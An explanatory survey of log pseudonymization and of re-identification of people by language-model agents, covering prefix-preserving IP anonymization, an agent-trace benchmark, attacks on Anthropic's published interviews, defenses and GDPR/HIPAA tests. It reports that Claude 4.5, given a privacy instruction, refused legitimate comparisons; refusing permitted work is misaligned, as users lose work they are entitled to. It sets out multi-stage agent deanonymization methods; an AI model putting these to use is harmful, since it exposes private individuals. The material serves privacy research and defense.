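*Proteus* (Goutam, Kippen et al., 2026) describes a system for phone logs that changes keys daily. The system replaces each sensitive value with a persistent keyed hash, then encrypts the hash with that day's key. Someone who copies the logs on several days can't use the resulting tokens to link entries across days. An investigator given one week's keys can follow a person's activity during that week without seeing the person's name. The system protects only values that an earlier step has recognized as sensitive. Changing keys also doesn't hide habits, as the weekly pseudonyms in the electricity data showed.

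One key per task might be a sensible choice for an agent test. Jansen would then have the same token in the log, ticket and chat thread about the failed login, and a new token in the next incident. This works only if each task has its own excerpt of the archive. If a hundred tasks share a simulated office and the same months of chat, Jansen needs one token throughout.

### The Summit release

Oak Ridge National Laboratory chose dataset-wide tokens when it published records from the login nodes where users of its Summit supercomputer prepare and submit jobs. Every hour during 2020 and 2021, a script ran Unix commands on these nodes and saved the output, which showed who was logged in, which programs they were running and the state of their jobs. The release has about 175 million lines and covers 1,967 users and nearly 1.8 million jobs.

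In *Pseudonymization at Scale*, Maheshwari, Skluzacek and colleagues (2022) listed all usernames, project names and IP addresses, assigned each a substitute, and replaced it throughout the files. They had considered removing identities completely but decided that this would destroy too much of the data's structure, because readers could count all jobs but not the jobs of each user or project. One computer would have needed more than 20 hours to make the replacements, so they spread the work over many and finished in about two hours. The method also creates a table that connects the substitutes to the originals. The laboratory's staff can use it to act on what researchers find, but anyone who stole it could undo the pseudonymization.

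Finding every username was difficult even though there were few users. Some Unix commands cut usernames off after eight characters, so one person could appear under two names. Usernames also appeared inside file and directory names, and some usernames were identical to the names of common Unix tools.

Maheshwari and colleagues give the example of Joseph Smith, whose username is `joesmith` and who keeps his files in a directory called `joe`. Their program replaces the username but leaves the directory, which suggests that a user called Joe ran the command. Replacing `joe` everywhere would also change the name of a text editor that appears in the data.

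The paper acknowledges that outside information could reveal who is behind a pseudonym, but it does not try to identify anyone. The release contains a lot of data that an attacker could use, including two years of hourly login records under one token per user. The Dartmouth wireless users were recognizable from less than a week of observed movements. Login times may be less distinctive than movements between buildings, so the comparison suggests a risk but does not measure it.

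### Network addresses with matching prefixes

*Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) reports that 86% of surveyed practitioners consider IP addresses sensitive and that 80% of software logs contain them. These addresses need special treatment because their first digits show which network a machine belongs to. Replacing each one with a random token would hide which machines share a network, which an engineer may need to know to diagnose a network fault.

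Prefix-preserving anonymization keeps this information. A computer stores an IP address as 32 bits, each 0 or 1. If two addresses agree in exactly their first k bits, their substitutes also agree in exactly the first k. *Preserving Both Privacy and Utility in Network Trace Anonymization* (2018) gives the rule that the best-known method, Crypto-PAn, uses for the i-th bit:

new bit i = old bit i ⊕ f(old bits 1 to i−1)

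The function f depends on a secret key and returns 0 or 1, and ⊕ flips the bit if f returns 1. Two addresses with the same first bits get the same flips, so their substitutes match until the first bit where the originals differ.

For example, 10.20.30.40 might become 181.66.9.12, and its neighbor 10.20.30.200 might become 181.66.9.133. An attacker who identifies the first machine, perhaps because it is the busiest web server, then knows the first three numbers of every real address whose substitute begins with 181.66.9.

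An attacker can also send recognizable traffic to a network while its owner is recording, then look for that traffic in the release. Reiss and colleagues mention another weakness that affects any consistent substitutes. Network traces often contain scans, in which one machine contacts addresses in numerical order. The order of the substitutes in the log then reveals the order of the real addresses, and a few known addresses are enough to infer many of the others.

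### Rescaled numbers

In its 2011 trace, Google mainly wanted to protect commercial secrets, such as the size of its machines. It divided all processor and memory figures by the capacity of the largest machine, so that machine's capacity became 1.0, and reduced the figures' precision.

Reiss and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, expected that reporting processor usage as a fraction of the largest machine's capacity would fail to hide the number of cores. Many programs keep one core busy, so a chart of usage across all tasks has a clear peak at one core. If the largest machine had 16 cores, the peak would appear at 0.0625, and a reader could calculate the number of cores. In Google's data, the peak remained visible even after the researchers rounded usage to the nearest fifth of a core. Adding random noise doesn't help much either, because a reader can average it out over many similar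 tasks.

The same reasoning applies to numbers that could identify a person. Suppose a publisher divides all row counts by a secret number, 1,000,000, so that a job with 48,213 rows shows 0.048213. An attacker who knows the true count for any one job can work out the secret number and recover the other counts. Rounding protects better, because a job shown as 0.048 could have had any count from about 47,500 to 48,500.

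Shifting timestamps has a similar weakness, since a publicized outage or a maintenance notice can reveal the shift. Reiss and colleagues warn that the date of a Gmail outage could also show which unnamed service was Gmail.

In its 2011 trace, Google replaced job names and the names of the people or services that submitted jobs with keyed hashes, which stay the same when a job runs again. Google announced that the trace had no information about end users, which is true of its customers but doesn't cover the employees who submitted jobs. In the 2019 trace, a software error left the user column empty. According to *Update on the cluster trace v3*, Google later filled it with disguised usernames, which let readers group jobs by user in data that was already public.

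### Dropped fields

Deleting a field prevents anyone from reading it, but the remaining record may be of little use. *Anonymization of System Logs for Privacy and Storage Benefits* reports that removing the sensitive terms from the Taurus logs, about a third of all terms, left about 90% of the entries meaningless. Reiss and colleagues recommend dropping or heavily altering free text in particular.

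### A benchmark of exported agent traces

Deletion can also make a trace less useful without hiding who it concerns. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues measured both effects on the same traces. They simulated a company whose agent handles many customers' records and sometimes makes mistakes. In one case, the agent should have delivered 64 records belonging to customer A but delivered 16 belonging to customer B. An outside engineer fixing this needs to know that the records belong to the wrong customer, but not either customer's name.

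The researchers built three workflows with invented customers and ran them 240 times, including 210 runs with a deliberate fault. They then exported the trace of each run in 15 versions. A repair program read each version and could propose a change to the workflow's settings. A trusted system applied the change to a copy, reran the workflow and checked the output. Twenty of the faulty runs produced correct output without a repair, so they count as successes for every version where the repair program changed nothing.

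A separate program simulated the attacker. Given a list of 32 customers, it searched the trace for their account identifiers and e-mail addresses and scored each customer. It uniquely identified the requested customer if that customer alone had the highest score.

| Version of the trace | Correct output (of 210 faulty executions) | Customer uniquely identified (of 240) | Customer's full identifier or e-mail found (of 240) |
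|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Sensitive fields removed | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub, a redaction tool | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution-scoped pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Pattern redaction replaced both customers' identifiers with placeholders, so the repair program could no longer check whether they matched. The program missed all 60 faults that involved another customer's records and 10 of the 30 that involved changed amounts. These 70 misses account for the drop from 210 to 140.

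Redaction left identifying information about the requested customer, especially in notifications that contained the e-mail address in an encoded or altered form. After pattern redaction, a simple search identified the customer in 49 executions. When the attacker also searched for addresses with different spacing or with "at" and "dot" written out, the number rose to 225. Each group of eight executions shared a customer, so these 225 successes involve at most 30 different people.

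The original traces revealed the requested customer every time but produced only 65 unique matches. They often revealed other customers too, which left the attacker's program with a tie for first place. Redaction broke the tie by removing the other customers' identifiers. The low number doesn't mean the original traces are safer, because an engineer reading one would see who had made the request.

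The two most successful versions remove the identifiers but preserve the comparison between customers. In the first, the exporter adds a comparison fact to the trace, which is a statement such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". In the second, the exporter replaces each customer's identifiers with an execution-scoped pseudonym, a token that stays the same within one execution, and the repair program makes the comparison itself. Both versions allowed correct output in all 210 faulty executions, and the attacker identified nobody.

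The zero for pseudonyms is partly due to the test's design. Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym program for the same identifier formats that the attacker searched for. The result shows that the program replaced every identifier in those formats, but real traces may contain other identifiers, such as a customer's nickname in a complaint.

Xu and colleagues chose comparison facts that suited the repair program, which could also have given it an advantage. They therefore tried a second, independently written program on 42 other faulty executions. It succeeded in all 42 with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts, and 28 with each of pattern redaction and removed fields. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most two losses compared with the original traces, so comparison facts narrowly missed the standard.

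In two of the three lost cases, the program needed the character that separated a file's columns, which the facts didn't include. In the third, the facts showed equal transaction counts but different total amounts. The program treated this as an additional fault, found two equally good repairs and chose neither. The pseudonymized trace kept the transaction numbers, which showed that the amounts differed only because the transactions belonged to different customers.

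### Links between traces and known row counts

An attacker who can't name a customer may still recognize that two traces concern the same customer. Xu and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a pair of traces with the same customer and input looks more alike than a pair with different ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Workflow | Comparison facts | Pseudonyms for one execution | Pseudonyms for one run |
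|---|---|---|---|
| File delivery | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reconciling accounts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Adding up transactions | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

As expected, tokens that lasted for a whole run let the attacker link traces perfectly. But in one workflow, linking also worked well even when the tokens changed with every execution. The traces contained other values that could repeat, including hashes of the data, though the researchers didn't measure how much these contributed.

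An attacker could identify some customers from row counts without using any tokens. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the number of rows each customer had in the database, which a business partner might know from an invoice or a report. The attacker compared these numbers with the row count in the trace. The comparison identified the requested customer in 97 of 240 executions under each of the 15 policies, including the metadata-only version. In the other 143, the count matched no customer, several customers or the wrong one.

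Only three of the 32 customers had any rows, so an attacker who knew which three could have guessed right in about 80 executions. The rate in a real company could be much higher or lower. Many small customers might have exactly 64 rows, but a customer with 48,213 would probably be the only one with that count.

Removing seven fields with counts of rows, bytes and keys from the comparison-fact version stopped the attack completely. The original repair program still produced correct output in all 210 faulty executions because it didn't need those numbers. Xu and colleagues didn't try the independent program on this version or measure how easily an attacker could link the traces in it. Some repairs in other systems will depend on exact counts, such as when an engineer needs to find where a program lost 12 rows.

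All these workflows followed fixed scripts. An agent based on a language model also writes explanations and chooses what to put into its tool calls, so it can copy an identifier to a place the exporter isn't designed to check. In another 144 executions, Xu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, run the workflows. They removed the sensitive fields and then searched only the model's explanations, its tool calls and the replies. They still found the requested customer's identifier or e-mail address in 127 of the 144 executions.

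## Re-identification by language-model agents

Xu and colleagues attacked their exported traces with a program that searched for account identifiers, e-mail addresses and row counts. Such a program can't use a remark about a conference talk or a child in hospital to identify someone. The Netflix attack was similarly limited because it needed film ratings in both datasets. A skilled investigator can follow up a remark, but this takes hours, and few people are worth that much effort. A language-model agent with web search can read the remark, look for people who might fit it and compare them, usually within minutes and for a few dollars at most.

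*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with professional investigators on intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers. The agents did as well as the investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. The study tested profiling rather than re-identification, because the agents started with the volunteers' identities.

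### The stages of an attack

Lermen and colleagues divide an attack into four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. Suppose an attacker has the insurance archive in which `user_417` stands for Marta Jansen. A model first extracts what all the text under that token reveals about the person, such as a job maintaining staff directories, a young son and a writing style. The attacker then searches a collection of public profiles for those most similar to this summary. Next, a stronger model reasons about the shortlist, looking for details that agree or conflict. For example, an engineer who left the insurer in January can't have repaired its directory program in March. Finally, the model rates its confidence, and the attacker discards any match below a threshold.

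The Netflix attack also used a search and a threshold, but it had no reasoning stage. When Lermen and colleagues matched professional profiles to forum accounts and required 99% precision, search alone found 4.4% of the accounts. Adding a reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%.

### Forum users

In their most realistic test, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent web access and summaries of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A model removed names, links and account handles from the summaries but left employers and interests. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

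The researchers then ran larger tests with fixed lists of candidates. They compared their method with an adapted version of the Netflix attack.

| Task | People to find | Candidates | Found at 99% precision | Found by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a user of Reddit's main film forum to an account in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
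| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

If an attacker accepts 90% precision, the best result rises to 68%, while the older method still identifies almost nobody. The film forums were hard because the attacker's summaries contained only film reviews, and about half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the attack identified 3.1% of those users but 48.1% of the users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places.

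The attack became gradually less effective as the number of candidates grew. In the LinkedIn test, it found 68.3% of people when there were 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when there were 89,000, both at 90% precision.

All these figures assume that the person is somewhere in the list. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the precision when only a share π of the people have a match to find:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

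TPR is the share of people in the list whom the attack names correctly, and FMR is the share of them whom it names as someone else. FPIR is the share of people outside the list for whom the attack names anyone. If these rates are 50%, 2% and 2%, then 96% of the matches are correct when everyone is in the list, 71% when one person in ten is, and 20% when one in a hundred is.

An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision. That estimate is shaky because it allows only about one false match per million people without a match, and the researchers tested just 5,000 such people, too few to measure a rate that low.

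The people in the LinkedIn test had connected their accounts publicly, so they were probably less careful than most users about what they posted. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate the number of people found. They argue that the rate of false matches should carry over better to more private people, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often about them.

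### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Unlike the forum accounts, these were records a company had actually prepared for release.

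Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews in which scientists had been asked to describe a recent project. A model selected the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for the publications. Li checked the highest-confidence results by hand and accepted six. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee directly because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

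In their interviews, some scientists had criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Li reported the results to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had told members of the general workforce that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you."

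Other researchers repeated the attack on the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. Their agent named 11, nine of them correctly in the researchers' judgment, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified six scientists, though they can't tell whether these are the same six Li identified. One of them was identifiable from a description of their research philosophy that nearly matched the wording on a public profile.

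*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced a confident answer for 124, but 60 of those pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. The researchers repeated the search up to four times and accepted a name only if it came up at least three times, at least twice with high confidence, which left 43 matches. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) collected 53 identifiable interviews from the same 1,250 to test defenses, including some where the agent had found only a small group, such as a paper's coauthors.

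| Study | Interviews searched | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 participants | 43 | 3.4% |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 participants | 53, including small groups | 4.2% |

The high percentages come from interviews that the researchers selected for describing findable work. Li's six matches are 4.8% of all 125 scientists, and the nine from Lermen and colleagues are 7.2%. The 3.4% figure is the better guide to a mixed group of workers, but it isn't a firm estimate either, because nobody has the participants' real names to check against and an agent can make the same mistake four times in a row. The strict rule may also have excluded some correct names.

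### Interviews with known answers

To measure success properly, Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a test for which they knew every answer. They collected 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and gathered details from the web pages these people had linked to. A language model used those details to write an invented interview with each person about AI at work. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers and blocked search results from the forum. Human judges who tried to tell the invented interviews from real Anthropic ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

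Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of these used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching for misuse.

The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good indicator of which answers were correct. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names a model marked as high or very high confidence. An attacker could therefore run the agent on everyone and follow up only the high-confidence answers.

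Removing web search made the attack weaker but didn't stop it. Three open-weight models still identified 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. With search, some models often guessed a name first and used the web to confirm it. Cutting an agent test off from the internet is therefore useful, but it leaves some risk for people who are well known online. It probably protects ordinary employees much better, since models have had less chance to learn about them.

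When agents could search, their main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the agent gave the correct answer in 91.2% of cases, but even in the most successful configuration, the name appeared for only 53.3% of the people. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51% of professors, whose publications and employers are easy to look up, but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

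### Defenses against agents

Wen and Li tested defenses on 143 of the 822 interviews, using 12 of the configurations. They chose interviews that at least one of these configurations had already identified, including easy and hard ones. The success rate without a defense was therefore much higher than in the full test.

| Defense | People identified, average of 12 configurations | People identified by the most successful configuration |
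|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names, places and similar entities | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The masking tool was Presidio, which also left customer identifiers in Xu and colleagues' traces. It did little here because the identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a mention of a role, a project and a range of years. Replacing details with false ones prevented every agent configuration from naming the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. In some other cases, the agent noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.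 False details would also cause problems in an agent test if a changed office or date in a ticket no longer matched the log.

Instructing the agent not to identify anyone worked best on average, but this can protect people only from an agent that the developer controls, since a buyer of the archive would leave the instruction out. Its effect also varied widely between models. With the instruction, one configuration of GPT-5.6 Terra never named anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick still gave a name in 139 of 143 interviews.

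An agent that follows the instruction may still find the person's name while searching. Across all configurations, the agents withheld a name 989 times, and in 37% of those cases the correct name had already appeared in their search results. A developer who keeps the agent's trace would then have the name on file, even though the final answer doesn't contain it.

Li and colleagues had better results with a more elaborate method. An agent with web search first looks for details that could identify the interviewee. A model then masks those passages, writes several replacements and keeps the version that reveals least. Depending on the model they used, attackers identified 26 to 40 of the 53 identifiable interviews after masking with Presidio, but at most seven after this method.

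The rewritten interviews kept 72–76% of the information the researchers counted as useful, namely facts about the interviewees and what they said, while the masked interviews kept about 96%. A researcher looking for common opinions might accept the loss from rewriting, but it matters more in an agent test. If rewriting turns "my sync job" into "a routine task", the agent can no longer find the failed job in the scheduler log.

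### Location records

Interviews contain many descriptions that an agent can search for online. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, started instead from coordinates and times like those that smartphones produce and brokers sell. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland and, with their consent, simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real homes and workplaces. The simulation added random errors, gaps and invented leisure stops.

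The agents inferred where each person probably slept and worked. They then converted these locations into addresses, checked in a Swiss building register whether the home was a single household, and looked for residents in public directories. They tested the best candidate with further searches. The process stopped if the evidence was too weak at any stage.

The researchers had checked by hand which of the 43 participants could be identified unambiguously from public sources, and found 25. The agents correctly named 18 people, which is 72% of those 25 and 41.9% of all participants. They gave one other name, which was wrong. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average.

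Thees and colleagues' sample was more ordinary than the one in AgentDoxx because they hadn't selected people for being visible online. But the sample was small, and the simulated visits always centered on the true addresses. The attack also depended on Swiss registers. It succeeded because coordinates lead to a building and public directories connect many buildings to names. A company's door-access or wireless records could allow a similar attack if they showed where employees live or travel, but no comparable directory connects the number of processors a job requested to a name.

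### Identification during ordinary analysis

Ko and colleagues examined whether agents identify people while carrying out other work, as well as in these attacks, where someone wanted to identify a person. They created pairs of fictional ten-record tables. In each pair, only one table had names or customer numbers, and exactly one person appeared in both. The shared details included product categories and refunds in some pairs, and working hours and entries to restricted areas in others.

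The researchers gave the agents the same tables with different requests. Some were ordinary questions, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. On these, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 70–80% of cases, depending on the kind of details in the tables. The range was 25–50% for o4-mini and 0–25% for GPT-5. When the user asked for people who appeared in both tables, GPT-5's success rate rose to 80–90%.

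These numbers are better evidence of the models' tendencies than of the risk in a real company. Each table had ten records, so the shared person was easy to find, and Ko and colleagues designed the tasks to require both tables, so connecting the two records was a natural step. Each percentage is also based on only 20 cases. Still, an agent investigating a failed job may have to combine a log with a staff directory in the same way.

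An instruction to protect privacy reduced these accidental identifications to between 0% and 7%, but the agents' success at the requested analysis fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Success fell much further when the user asked about a specific person. Claude 4.5 then completed 45% of the tasks instead of 99%, because it also refused legitimate comparisons. In an agent test, such an instruction could lower the score of an agent that could otherwise solve the task.

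### Tickets and chat messages

Tickets and chat messages are the records in a company archive that most resemble the interviews and forum posts in these studies. In them, people describe their work in their own words and mention colleagues, trips and personal problems. An archive also contains far more text from each person than one interview does, and in the film forums, identification became much easier as shared details accumulated.

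A buyer who knows which company produced the archive also has far fewer candidates to consider, a few hundred employees instead of 89,000 forum users. The agents that Paleka and colleagues tested can cheaply collect facts about each employee, for example by inferring a person's time zone from code changes. An attacker could have an agent profile the whole staff and then compare the profiles with the tokens in the archive. Nobody has tested this combination, but each step works on its own.

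Other differences make identification harder. The people in AgentDoxx had advertised themselves online, and the scientists in Li's study had published the work they described. Much of what a claims handler writes about, such as an internal ticket, has no public counterpart for an agent to find. An attacker with only the web would therefore probably succeed less often with typical office staff than with forum users or published scientists. A former colleague who gives the agent a few remembered facts would remove much of this difficulty.

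### Transcripts of work with AI agents

The closest evidence on agent transcripts comes from *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), which studied programmers' sessions with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The researchers kept only what the programmers had typed and removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names. They considered an AI provider that has a user's earlier sessions under a real name and tries to recognize that user's new, anonymous sessions.

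The attack used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. It linked at least one new session to the right person for about 50–75% of roughly 30 known users. At the threshold used, 10% of unknown users also had a session wrongly attributed to someone. At the same threshold, the attack linked at most about 10% of users in a larger collection of general chatbot conversations.

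Counting a user as identified after a single correct link favors the attacker, since an active programmer provides many chances. The programmers may also have kept working on the same projects, so the subject matter could have identified them as much as their style. Even so, the result suggests a risk for publishers who give each task its own tokens, because Jansen's requests to a coding agent might still be recognizable as one person's work. Rewriting the text to hide its style barely reduced the number of users identified.

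This attacker needed earlier sessions with names attached and didn't search the web. Ko and colleagues tried the harder case with 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 users. A web-searching agent named one of them correctly. They had chosen the 30 from 1,916 sessions and excluded those that were mainly about debugging, so their test is weak evidence about the technical sessions that make up most coding transcripts.

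### Scheduler logs and other system records

No published study appears to have used an agent to identify people in a real system log, such as a scheduler log or cloud trace. The results for interviews can't substitute for such a study, because a log line with a token, a node count and a running time gives an agent almost nothing to search for.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an agent could identify who wrote 1,000 news articles without bylines. The agent listed 20 possible authors for each article. The list included the true author for 1.2% of the articles when the agent used web search and its own knowledge, and for 78.1% when it had a prepared database of authors and their earlier writing. The agent used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so a current model might well do better. But an article contains little information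 about its author, and a job record contains even less about its user.

Agents can also re-identify people in tables if an attacker supplies the candidates. Ko and colleagues gave agents the ratings of 1,000 Netflix subscribers and two slightly inaccurate facts about one of them. GPT-5 found the right record in 79.2% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%, compared with 56–60% for the original method. The agents had general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, and nobody had to write a matching program.

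An agent could plausibly collect node counts, programs and dates from the publications of everyone who used a computing center and compare them with the center's job log. This would remove much of the labor that has protected users so far, but it wouldn't make their jobs more distinctive.

The Summit records would be a natural target because their tokens are persistent. Maheshwari and colleagues report finding misuse in such records, including users who gamed the system's policies or did all their computing on the login nodes. Anyone who linked a token to a name could learn whether that scientist had done either.

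## Legal tests of anonymity and how one held up

A laboratory that publishes records like Summit's, or a company that sells its tickets, also has to decide whether the data are legally anonymous. This matters most in Europe because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. The holder can keep, sell and reuse such data without needing a legal basis or having to answer deletion requests.

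### The European test

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, which helps interpret the regulation's articles, whether data is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that the chance of identifying someone needn't be zero but must be "insignificant in reality". The chance may be that low because identification is impossible, is against the law, or would take disproportionate time, money and labor.

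Identifying someone doesn't require a name. An advertiser that follows a person from site to site under a pseudonym has identified that person, because it can tell them apart from others and treat them differently.

The same records can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. An insurer that keeps the list of tokens can look up who `user_417` is. A buyer without the list might be unable to, but here the buyer can find Marta Jansen's code change in a public repository, so the archive would be personal data for the buyer too.

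The EDPB also says that a contract forbidding identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition, since the parties can revise or ignore it. Such a contract can only complement technical measures. Nor should sellers rely on a buyer's lack of motive, which is hard to prove and may change. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it, so protecting most of the staff isn't enough.

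The holder checks the data against three criteria. "No Record Isolation" means no combination of values belongs to only one person. "No Linkage" means nobody can match the data to other information about the same person. "No Inference" means that the data reveal nothing significant about an individual beyond what is true of people in general. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. A log with lasting tokens will almost always fail the first, because the EDPB treats everything known to concern one person as a single record.

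The public consultation on these draft guidelines ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since then.

National regulators already apply similar criteria. In September 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a database on a million patients, as Hennis reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (2026). IQVIA had replaced each name with a code that never changed and stored it next to the patient's year of birth, sex and location. In its defense, the company cited a favorable risk score based on k-anonymity. The authority replied that such a score covers only some of the attributes, and that data is not anonymous if the company is able to re-identify patients, whether or not it intends to. Doctors had also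 typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, so the database contained direct identifiers for 3,370 patients. A company that sold its tickets with persistent tokens and unchecked free text would have the same two problems.

### Lists of fields and assessments of risk

HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, offers two ways to de-identify data, which Rijo describes in *Explaining de-identification* (2026). Under the first, called safe harbor, the holder removes a fixed list of 18 categories of information, including names, e-mail addresses and every part of a date except the year. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under the second, called expert determination, a person with statistical expertise examines the data and records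 a finding that the risk of re-identification is very small.

A list of details to remove is easy to apply and audit, because anyone can check whether a column of names is gone. But it doesn't work well for a company archive. If Jansen's employer followed the safe harbor list, it would delete the dates and times, and an agent could no longer tell whether the job failed before or after the ticket arrived. It would also leave in most of the message about the sick son.

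An assessor judging risk can consider such a message and who will read it, but the result then depends on the assessor's assumptions. The US standards institute NIST published a guide for federal agencies, SP 800-188, in September 2023. It combines traditional removal of identifiers with formal mathematical methods, and includes a caution about the limits of removing identifiers. The international standard ISO/IEC 27559:2022 covers the data and the conditions of access together, and recommends having friendly testers attack the data. Following it doesn't by itself make data anonymous under the GDPR.

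### The chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds

Assessments of this kind usually divide the risk into two parts. d'Entremont and colleagues write it as

R = P(A) × P(D|A)

P(A) is the probability of an attack, and P(D|A) is the probability that an attack, if it happens, identifies a given person. "Attack" here includes an analyst accidentally recognizing a friend and a thief stealing the files. If there is a 30% chance of an attack, and an attack would identify 2% of the people in the data, each person's risk of being identified is 0.6% on average.

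Deleting fields or coarsening values reduces P(D|A), the probability that an attempt to deanonymize the data succeeds. Locked rooms, audits and contracts reduce P(A), the probability that someone tries. The publisher of a public release can't control who tries, so nearly all the protection has to come from changing the data. A private seller has more freedom, because a low estimate of P(A) makes up for data that are easy to attack.

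The estimate of P(A) is less reliable than that of P(D|A). A tester can measure P(D|A) by attacking the data, but P(A) depends on the future behavior of people who would hide any attack they carried out. The formula also gives only an average, so the result is the same whether 2% of the staff are certain to be identified and the rest are safe, or everyone has a 2% chance of being identified. Only the second case comes close to what the EDPB expects.

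### Google's search data

The fullest public test of these ideas concerns web searches. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymized search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. In its first version of the dataset, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the past 13 months. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, this threshold and a second one removed 90–100% of unique queries. Only one company licensed the data, and it acquired only a small sample.

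On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to use a different method. d'Entremont and colleagues summarize its four technical steps:

1. Google removes account, device and network identifiers, and keeps only the day of each search.
2. It deletes every query that contains a rare name or other rare term, meaning one that at most 50 signed-in users searched for in the previous 13 months. It also deletes the longest 5% of queries in each language.
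3. It replaces exact locations with regions and exact viewing times with ranges. Each combination of day, language, region and type of device must cover at least 1,000 signed-in users.
4. It groups at most three related queries under a random identifier, so no one receives a longer search history.

The fourth step removes persistent user numbers like the one that exposed Thelma Arnold in AOL's logs. The second step keeps far more text than Google's original rule because it applies the threshold to each term rather than the whole query. A search for a Leeds hospital, a directory program and an insurance company could pass if all three are well known, even if only one person ever searched for them together.

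The third step mostly produces groups much larger than the minimum. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* reports that 95% of users are in groups of at least 29,000. But the grouping ignores the query text, so a revealing query can still stand out within a large group.

### Controls on the companies that receive the data

The Commission expects these four steps to leave a residual risk, which controls on the recipients then make insignificant.

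A search engine may use the data only to improve its search service, not to train general-purpose AI models or profile consumers. It must keep the data in a separate environment, where nobody may query them together with another dataset or copy them elsewhere. The contract bans re-identification, including attempts to rebuild someone's search history from similar queries. The search engine must delete the data within 13 months and may share them only with contractors bound by the same rules. It must also test its models for memorized searches before deploying them.

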